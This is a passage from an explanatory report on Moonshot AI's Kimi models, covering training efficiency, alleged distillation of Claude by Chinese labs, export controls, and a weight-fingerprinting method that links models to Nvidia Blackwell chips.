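Low-precision arithmetic is another well-known way to speed up training. Chips can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu assume about 1.5 times as many for the H800. Lower precision also causes rounding errors, which can make the model worse. K2 gained little from this method. Moonshot's early tests suggested it might reduce quality, so the company used 8-bit numbers only to store some intermediate results and did the calculations at higher precision. Of the MiniMax and Z.ai models in Denain and Wu's sample, only MiniMax-M2 was trained in 8-bit arithmetic.

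Moonshot AI says it trained K3 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values from fine-tuning onwards, so that the model could adapt to the rounding that low precision causes. If all the weights are in the 4-bit format, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, roughly half what they would at one byte each. This makes K3 cheaper to run, both for users and during reinforcement learning.

### Cheaper memory and cheaper answers

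To generate each token, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The server stores these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and the chip has to read it for every token it generates. With long texts, memory can therefore become the limit before computing power does.

DeepSeek reduced the memory its models use with multi-head latent attention, which Moonshot adopted for K2. The server stores one short, compressed record for each token instead of the full keys and values. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that this cuts memory per token by a factor of about 43 in DeepSeek V3's configuration. Moonshot also gave K2 half as many attention heads as V3. In its tests, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2%, but would have increased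 the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token text by 83%.

K3 goes further. Three out of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size, the matrix S. In the basic version of the method, each new token updates the table as follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ (Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ) kₜᵀ

Here kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value. The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the table currently returns for that key, the bracketed term is the error, and βₜ sets how much of the error to correct. Moonshot's version adds adjustable rates of forgetting for different parts of the table. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with ordinary attention it grows with the square of the length. But a table of fixed size can't recall everything exactly, so every fourth layer still uses ordinary attention. The memory saving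 is also smaller than you would expect from the formula, because a server has to store copies of the table along the way to reuse earlier work. vLLM, a widely used serving program, stores one every 32,000 tokens.

Moonshot's serving system, Mooncake, uses separate groups of machines to process the user's input and to generate the answer. Processing the input is mostly arithmetic because the model can handle many tokens at once, while generating the answer one token at a time is mostly fetching data from memory. Mooncake can also pool the machines' caches, so that any machine can use what another has computed. This is especially useful for coding agents, which resend the whole conversation after every step. Moonshot reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work is already in the cache. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for new input, so at 90% the average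 is $0.57.

The Kimi models' longer answers cost users more, which partly offsets what Moonshot saved in training. To shorten them, Moonshot developed Toggle, a training method that alternates between rewarding correct answers of any length and rewarding only those within a length limit. Toggle cut the output of K2 Thinking by 25 to 30% with little effect on its scores. Even so, K2.5 used an average of 25,000 tokens per problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 15,000. K2.5 scored 96.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 95.0%, according to *Kimi K2.5*.

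### K3 used more compute

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2. Neither Moonshot's launch post nor the abstract of its technical report gives the number of training tokens, so an estimate has to assume one. Each trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
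| K2.5, including K2 | 32.6 billion | about 31 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| K3, if it saw as many tokens as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| K3, if it saw as many as K2.5 | 104 billion | 31 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

On either assumption, K3 used 25 to 50 times less compute than Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, again excluding reinforcement learning. The excluded compute is probably larger for K3 than for K2.5. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on a newsletter site, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which the model practises tasks) during K3's training and testing.

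Moonshot AI reports that K3 gets as much improvement from one unit of compute as K2 got from about 2.5. Part of this gain comes from Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier blocks of layers. In an ordinary model, each layer receives a running sum of everything before it, in which early results fade. Chen and colleagues put the gain from this change at 1.25 times. If the gains multiply, the new attention layers, the sparser experts (16 of 896 active), and the changes to data and training together account for the remaining factor of two. These are Moonshot's own measurements, and nobody outside the company can repeat them because they don't have its training data.

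Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, it used 3.2 times as much physical compute, and better algorithms multiplied that by 2.5, for 8 times the effective compute. Moonshot seems to have intended physical compute to contribute more, and tripling the arithmetic per token suggests it didn't believe better methods could replace compute. According to the same commentary, Moonshot argues in its technical report that open developers had neglected the size of their models, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless this changed.

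### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Using another company's model as the teacher, a lab would typically proceed in four steps:

1. Its staff write prompts for the skill they want, such as fixing errors in a program, or have a model write them.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
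3. They discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
4. They train the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token.

In the last step, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave it. This is the same procedure as ordinary training on text, except that the text comes from a better model.

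A lab that owns the teacher can also see the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine in-house teachers, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, which Moonshot distilled into a single student for K3. Outsiders usually get only the text, but they can still use a rival's model in other ways, such as to grade the student's attempts or create tasks for reinforcement learning.

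Distillation works well for behavior that is visible in the teacher model's answers, such as breaking a problem into steps, deciding when to use a tool and responding to errors. It can't supply knowledge that the answers don't contain, and a student model that is too small or poorly trained can learn only so much from a good teacher. It also covers only what someone thought to ask, so a distilled model may do well on popular tasks and badly on others. This could explain the uneven scores of Chinese models, but so could developers giving priority to coding. Copying answers normally won't make a student better than its teacher, so a lab that wants to get ahead needs another method, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose results it can check.

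### The accusations

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, called the evidence substantial. Neither gave numbers. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but said its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text by OpenAI's models.

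The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published four weeks after K2.5. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, says three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
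| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The labs allegedly accessed Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, because such reasoning is useful for training reasoning models. In a later phase, Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

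To identify the labs, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data on Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls. Still, its claims are specific, and it would risk a good deal by inventing them.

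Showing that a lab collected Claude's answers would not prove that a particular model learned from them. Anthropic comes closest to proving that link in its case against MiniMax. It says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. For Moonshot, Anthropic gives no dates and doesn't name the Kimi model involved.

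Moonshot gives a different account in its technical reports. *Kimi K2.5* lists K2, K2 Thinking and a set of in-house expert models as the sources of its fine-tuning answers, and says that fine-tuning used no image examples. That leaves no obvious way for Claude's answers about images to have been used at that stage. But the in-house expert models could have learned from Claude, and the report doesn't say where they came from. Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence that a model learned from Claude, because the web is full of text that Claude wrote.

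If the account is true, it is also unsettled what the labs did wrong. Anthropic says they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method when a company applies it to its own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

Distillation can't have replaced Moonshot's main training run, but it could have replaced much of the work that comes after it. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude had 10,000 tokens each, they would total 34 billion tokens, only about 0.1% of what K2.5 trained on. For the later work, far less data is needed. For K2, Moonshot built a system of simulated tools and users that produced tens of thousands of good examples of tool use. If 50 exchanges make up one such example, 3.4 million exchanges would yield 68,000, as many as a large in-house project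 produces, and they would come from a stronger model.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are, and that chip controls also limit distillation because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. The first point is reasonable, but the second holds only for part of the process. Training K2.5 once on 34 billion tokens would take about 4,700 GPU-hours at 40% of peak, or little more than an hour on 4,000 chips. Simple copying takes so little compute that only the company that owns the teacher model can do much to stop it. Reinforcement learning on tasks taken from Claude would need far more compute, so a shortage of chips could matter there.

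### Does cheap training show that the controls fail?

The case against the controls is that they were supposed to deny Chinese labs the compute for strong models, but training K2.5, a strong model, took only a few thousand older chips for a couple of months.

One weakness of this argument is that the final run costs much less than the experiments and failed attempts around it. Denain and Wu could estimate the proportions for two Chinese companies because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. They took each company's spending on compute for research and development, estimated the cost of training its published models, and compared the two:

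| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At these shares, K2 and K2.5 would have cost Moonshot between $30 million and $350 million in compute, not $7 million to $34 million. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

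Followers ought to need fewer experiments, since they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does the size of its alleged campaign against Claude. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to 12.2% without its video models. Denain and Wu treat that figure as a lower bound because they couldn't remove video research from the total. They call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The totals are more informative than the shares, since OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either Chinese company, mostly on finding out what works.

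Comparing K2.5 with Grok 4 also doesn't separate the effect of country from the effect of release date. K2.5 came out six months later, when everyone knew more about training, and any lab should need less compute to reach a level that another lab has already reached. To show that Chinese labs are more efficient, one would have to compare models of similar ability from the same month, but American labs rarely publish their compute figures.

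Chinese labs, including Moonshot, publish their methods in detail, so American labs can adopt them and the Chinese advantage from a new method may last only months. Suppose that an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and the Chinese lab finds a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient. The American lead in effective compute falls from tenfold to fourfold, then returns to tenfold once the American lab adopts the method. American labs may also have already known some of the methods. Other Chinese labs may gain the most from publication. For example, Moonshot's K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and refines DeepSeek's way of spreading work evenly among the experts.

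Moonshot's workarounds for changing numbers of chips look like the product of scarcity, and some people credit the export controls with forcing Chinese labs to be efficient. But sparse experts and better optimisers save money for any lab, and one with plenty of chips could have used the savings to train a bigger model.

More efficient training weakens the controls if their aim is to keep China from ever having models of a given ability. Each gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips China needs, and a model like K2.5 already needs only a few thousand. No control that leaves large companies with tens of thousands of chips can prevent such a model. In 2022, Sullivan described the aim as staying as far ahead as possible. For that aim, the cost of K2.5 matters much less than how much more the American labs can do with the same methods and many times the compute.

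## Which chips were the models trained on?

Moonshot trained K2.5 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. For K3 it very probably used Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for China, and nobody has reported that such a licence exists. The best evidence comes from K3's weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, published it in November 2026 in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. His analysis can't show whether Moonshot got the chips from smugglers or rented them in another country, which would have quite different implications for the export controls.

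### Where the chips came from

Chinese labs first became famous for models trained on legally purchased chips. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. K2.5, also trained on H800s, came out more than two years after Washington ended sales of that chip, so labs can keep training new models for years on chips they bought before a ban. The weaker H20 and the delayed H200 probably contributed less to training.

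Smugglers buy restricted chips where the sale is legal and conceal that the chips are going to China. The most specific allegation against a model developer concerns DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* says that The Information, a technology news site, cited six unnamed people who said DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwell chips, using fake data centres as fronts. Nvidia dismissed the story. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives The Information's figure as about 2,000. When Reuters asked about DeepSeek's chips before the release of V4, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

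US officials have since asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. CFR found it notable that DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 paper. The omission is suggestive, but many developers with nothing to hide also don't name their chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no public indication of the training hardware for more than 40%.

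Until November 2026, the rules still allowed Chinese labs to rent chips abroad. A lab could send its data to a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia and download the finished weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* concluded, with some hesitation, that such rentals were legal, and cited Tencent's deal with the American company Oracle as an example.

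The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips were going into data centres in Malaysia for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that both ByteDance and Alibaba had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad.

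Moonshot may have both bought and rented GB300 chips. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that it had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. He relied on US intelligence and published no technical evidence. Ferreira (2026) pointed out in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that buying the servers would have meant getting around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

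Chinese chips have contributed little to training so far. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that developers trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models.

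### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The largest published estimate, by Epoch AI, is that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. Fernholz reports this figure in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* without a margin of error or a definition of "advanced". He also cites Epoch's estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips over the same two years.

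The two figures are hard to reconcile. Malaysia is the transit country that American officials and journalists discuss most, yet two million chips is more than seven times its total imports, most of which may have stayed in Malaysian data centres. The spending is also hard to account for, since two million chips would cost $40 billion even at $20,000 each, a low price for this class of hardware. The figure may include much less powerful chips, or Epoch's estimate may have been misreported. It is safer to treat the figure as a sign that the trade is large than as a count.

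Court cases give a lower bound on chip smuggling, since they cover only the schemes that investigators found. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that prosecutors under the second Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. These are allegations. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions that Nvidia B300s were visible from the internet on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator.

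Culper, an investment firm, argued in May 2026 that Chinese demand accounted for a significant share of Nvidia's revenue, partly through smuggling and partly through rented data centres. Culper is a short seller, so it profits when a company's share price falls. Like many estimates of "Chinese access", its claim combines smuggling, which is illegal, with renting, which was apparently legal.

### The Megaspeed investigation

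Smuggling and renting are hardest to tell apart in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power, and Fernholz puts it at the centre of the offshore trade with Chinese customers. American investigators suspect that some of its chips went to China. Nvidia could not tell from an invoice whether chips would be rented out or smuggled, because the two differ only after delivery.

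The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives the US government's account of the investigation. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed's site with Singaporean authorities and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

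Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a company linked to a Megaspeed executive was involved in smuggling banned chips to a data centre in Shanghai. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, and by mid-November prosecutors had announced no charges against either. Nobody has publicly connected Megaspeed's chips to training K3 or any other specific open-weight model.

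### How weights can identify a chip

DePue's method depends on how software fills a model's weights with random-looking starting values just before training. A generator computes these values from a single number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, divides this job among many threads, which run in parallel on the chip. Each thread produces its own sequence and places the numbers at regular intervals across the table of weights.

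DePue illustrates this with a small example. If 48 workers share the job, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 workers share it, the same three numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81. In general, with T workers, the k-th number from worker w lands at

position = w + (k − 1) × T.

Someone who knows the sequence can therefore work out T from where its numbers ended up. On a real chip, T depends on the number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For large sets of weights, each unit on Hopper and Blackwell chips runs 2,048 threads, so the layouts differ as follows:

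| Chips | Processing units | Workers (T) | Position of the first worker's second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | 270,337 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | 303,105 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | 311,297 |

Training changes almost all of a model's starting weights, but a few stay the same. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Some vocabularies include reserved tokens that never occur in the training data, so the rows for those tokens can keep their exact starting values. Other weights change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

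To identify the chip, DePue had to find the seed and the layout together. He searched about six trillion combinations for those that reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, some combinations will fit quite well by luck. As a rule of thumb, the best of N chance matches should be about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and

√(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7.

DePue's own calculation gives about 8. His strongest match for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average, so luck is not a plausible explanation. He also tested the seeds and layouts he found on weights he had kept out of the search.

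### What DePue found

Six models from four companies match Blackwell, and earlier models from the same companies match Hopper:

| Company | Earlier model, Hopper | Newer model, Blackwell | Blackwell group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | K2.5 (January 2026) | K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
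| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

Moonshot seems to have switched from Hopper chips gradually. Most of the weights in Kimi K2.7-Code, which it posted six weeks before K3, date from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3, as you would expect if Moonshot continued training K3. The six models therefore come from at most five separate training starts.

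DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used, and it was right every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched 152 processing units, consistent with the GB200s named in its technical report. This result is good but not conclusive, because a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

The physical tests are more convincing. DePue had found the same seed in DeepSeek V3 and V4-Flash, so he could run the same software on two chips and change only the hardware. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows correlated strongly, and training had partly altered the remaining 8, according to a Russian news report, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values of V3. Neither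 chip could reproduce the other model's values, and when the seed was changed by one, the values no longer matched.

For K3, DePue rented a GB200 and reproduced all 13 of the surviving rows he tested, a much smaller sample than for V4-Flash. The result fits Kratsios's accusation four months earlier that Moonshot had used GB300s, because K3 matches the GB200 and GB300 group but not the B200 and B300.

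The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper rather than Blackwell. He found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained entirely on a different kind of specialised AI chip.

### Limits of the method

The pattern identifies the chip that generated the starting values, but the lab could have trained the model on other chips. The simplest assumption is that a lab generates the starting values on the cluster where it will train the model, but the weights don't prove this. Ríos and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips. DePue's results neither confirm nor exclude this.

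A Hopper match also doesn't rule out later training on Blackwell chips. Alibaba could have started a model on H800s in China and continued on rented Blackwells in Malaysia, and the surviving values would still match Hopper. Nor does a match show that a lab used legally purchased chips, because H800s leave the same pattern as H100s, which the 2022 rules kept from China. The only evidence that Moonshot used H800s for K2 and K2.5 is the company's own statement.

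The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. DePue says he can't establish whether anyone violated the export controls.

AMD's MI300X can also produce the same layouts as Blackwell. DePue got them on a real MI300X by switching off all but 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units. He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of the 377 surviving values where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't run this check on the other five models, including K3, but he considers AMD very unlikely for them because a lab would have had to configure a whole cluster in the same odd way for no obvious reason. The MI300X is also restricted, so even if Moonshot used it, K3 still began on a chip that needed a US licence.

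The work has had little outside checking. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently verified the results. However, DePue has not named them, and both companies compete with the labs in question. According to a 14 November analysis that Soha cites, the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, not including V4-Pro or K3.1 Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Repeating them shouldn't be difficult, because the weights are public and anyone can rent a GB200. If the K3 result were wrong, Moonshot or an independent engineer could probably show it within days.

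The method may not work for long. It works only if the published weights still contain some of their starting values, and DePue found no usable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Now that he has explained it, a lab that wants to hide its hardware can overwrite the unused rows before publishing a model.

### How many Blackwells did K3 need?

Press reports disagree about the number of chips used to train K3. The Russian report gives 4,500, while the version of DePue's report dated 12 November gives a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 and a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The higher number probably comes from another version of DePue's report. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of about 12,000 chips for five training runs, which also seems to come from another version, as the best estimates in the 12 November version add up to between 6,600 and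 9,250. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* also gives a higher cost for the larger clusters, at $200 million to $300 million each, compared with $150 million to $200 million for the largest in the 12 November version.

None of these numbers comes from the weights themselves. DePue calculated them as

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × 35% × length of the run).

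A GB200 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 35% of that speed, one chip does about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations in 75 days. If K3's training took 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it needed roughly 1,700 to 3,500 chips. DePue's best estimate is in the middle of that range. When he applied the formula to DeepSeek V3, he got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

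That check shows the formula works when the inputs are known. For K3, outsiders don't know the length of the run, and DePue assumes the chips that started the model also trained it. The Vanguard reports that he and his colleagues are not confident in their counts. The estimates also exclude experiments and failed runs.

### China's computing power compared with America's

A few thousand chips is a small part of what China has. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that supports the controls, estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity. It credits the controls with much of that lead, although American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones.

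If the estimate counts chips by location, it overstates the American labs' advantage, because the Chinese total would leave out ByteDance's rented Blackwells in Malaysia. If Chinese companies rent capacity abroad equal to a fifth of what China has at home, the American lead falls from five times to about 4.2 times. It falls further if the rented chips are in American-owned data centres that the estimate counted on the US side. Smuggled chips cause a similar undercount, since nobody reports them.

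The lead also depends on policy. In an analysis of proposals to sell the H200 to China, the Institute for Progress calculated that unrestricted exports would leave the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much computing power as China. At the low end, the American lead would almost disappear. The result varies with Chinese demand and with how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips don't. The top of the range is higher than five, so the two estimates must measure different things and can't be read as before and after.

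### Does K3 show that the controls failed?

K3 is good evidence that the controls of 2025 and early 2026 did not keep Blackwell chips from Moonshot, but weak evidence about what controls would achieve if they did, because nobody has seen what Moonshot would have built without those chips. If smugglers supplied the chips, enforcement failed. If Moonshot rented them in Thailand, it may have broken no rule, since the controls did not prohibit renting. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies chips in mainland China and then let them do as they liked in Malaysia.

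Better enforcement of the controls would not necessarily have worked, though. K3 took perhaps 3,000 chips. The Blackwells that ByteDance was to use in Malaysia would be enough for twelve such runs at once, and even a tenth of the chips that Epoch reportedly estimates were smuggled would be enough for more than sixty. Enforcement would have to be almost perfect to stop one determined lab from training one model. It has a better chance of limiting how many large runs and experiments Chinese labs can carry out in total, and how many users they can serve, but that effect would hardly show up in a count of published models.

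It is also uncertain how much Moonshot needed Blackwells. An H800 does 16-bit arithmetic at about 40% of a GB200's speed, so finishing K3's training run in the same time would have taken roughly 5,000 to 7,600 H800s, or more if the slow links between them held them back. Moonshot may not have had that many to spare. If it did, the Blackwells saved it time and trouble, and without them K3 might have come out some months later with much the same abilities.

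## Where has the chip shortage held the labs back?

The chip shortage has most visibly affected how Chinese labs serve their users. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have all restricted access to a model, or charged more for it, when demand exceeded their computing power. The evidence that the shortage has delayed releases is weaker, because DeepSeek's longest delay has several possible explanations. The evidence that it has led labs to train smaller models or cancel experiments comes almost entirely from lab leaders, who have their own reasons to talk about scarcity.

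### Slow answers, closed sign-ups and higher prices

Moonshot ran short of capacity after launching K2, K2.5 and K3. A few days after K2 came out in July 2025, the company admitted on X that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", the Indian newspaper Mint reported later that month. After K2.5 came out, limits on how many tokens customers could process per minute quickly tightened, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars in advance for priority.

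On 19 July 2026, three days after opening K3 to users, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Existing subscribers kept their access. The Indian Express' *China’s Moonshot AI pauses new signups for Kimi K3* quotes the company's explanation that 48 hours of demand had come close to the limits of its capacity. In its Chinese notice, Moonshot said that requests had far exceeded its projections (TechNode, 2026). Many users found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

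K3 is awkward to host because it is too large for a standard server, which holds eight H200 chips. Its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes in 4-bit form, and each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs eleven chips for the weights alone. Storing users' conversations takes additional memory.

Z.ai had similar trouble. After it released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, it capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number, according to an article arguing for tighter export controls from the Asia Society, an American policy institute. In February 2026 Z.ai raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30% for new subscribers (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). In April it charged 8 to 17% more for its newest model, GLM-5.1.

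When DeepSeek launched V4-Pro the same month, it warned that a lack of high-end compute limited how many requests it could serve. It priced the model at up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash and expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in volume in the second half of the year. But ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* reported a permanent cut as early as May. A company that can't meet demand doesn't normally cut its price that much, so either DeepSeek had found more chips that spring or it had set the first price partly for other reasons.

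A pause three days after a launch may only mean that a company underestimated demand. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, stopped taking new ChatGPT Plus subscribers for about a month in late 2023 for that reason. But Moonshot had trouble meeting demand after three launches in a year, and two of its competitors also had trouble. Companies that could buy chips freely would probably have caught up eventually if they had the money, which Moonshot may not have had. Its revenue passed an annual rate of $100 million only in March 2026, while Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expected that serving K3 to millions of users would cost billions of dollars in chips and energy.

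The April 2025 restriction on the H20 is the US measure best linked to a specific shortage. Mint argued that losing this chip hurt Chinese labs more than any other restriction, because they preferred it for inference. K2's slow launch came three months later. Alibaba faced the same rules but had a large cloud business to keep its models running.

By 2026, though, Alibaba and Baidu had also raised their prices for AI computing. AlgeriaTech (2026) attributes the increases across the industry partly to more expensive chips and memory, and partly to companies wanting to make money from services they had offered almost for free. Export controls can explain some of the rise in chip and memory prices, but not much of the companies' desire to make money from these services.

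### Why serving runs short before training

At 6 operations per active parameter per token for training and 2 for running, a model with N active parameters that trained on D tokens has used as much arithmetic on its users as on its training when

2 × N × T = 6 × N × D, so T = 3 × D,

where T is the number of tokens it has processed for users. The size of the model cancels out. If K3 trained on 31 trillion tokens, it reaches that point after 93 trillion tokens of use. Five million people who each need 50,000 new tokens a day (leaving out text already in the cache) would get it there in a year.

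Equal arithmetic doesn't mean equal numbers of chips, because chips that generate text often wait for memory. Suppose that K3's developers train on GB200s at 35% of peak speed, but serve users at only 10%, and that demand at the busiest hour is twice the average:

| | Training K3 once, in 75 days | Serving five million users for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
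| Share of peak speed | 35% | 10% (assumed) |
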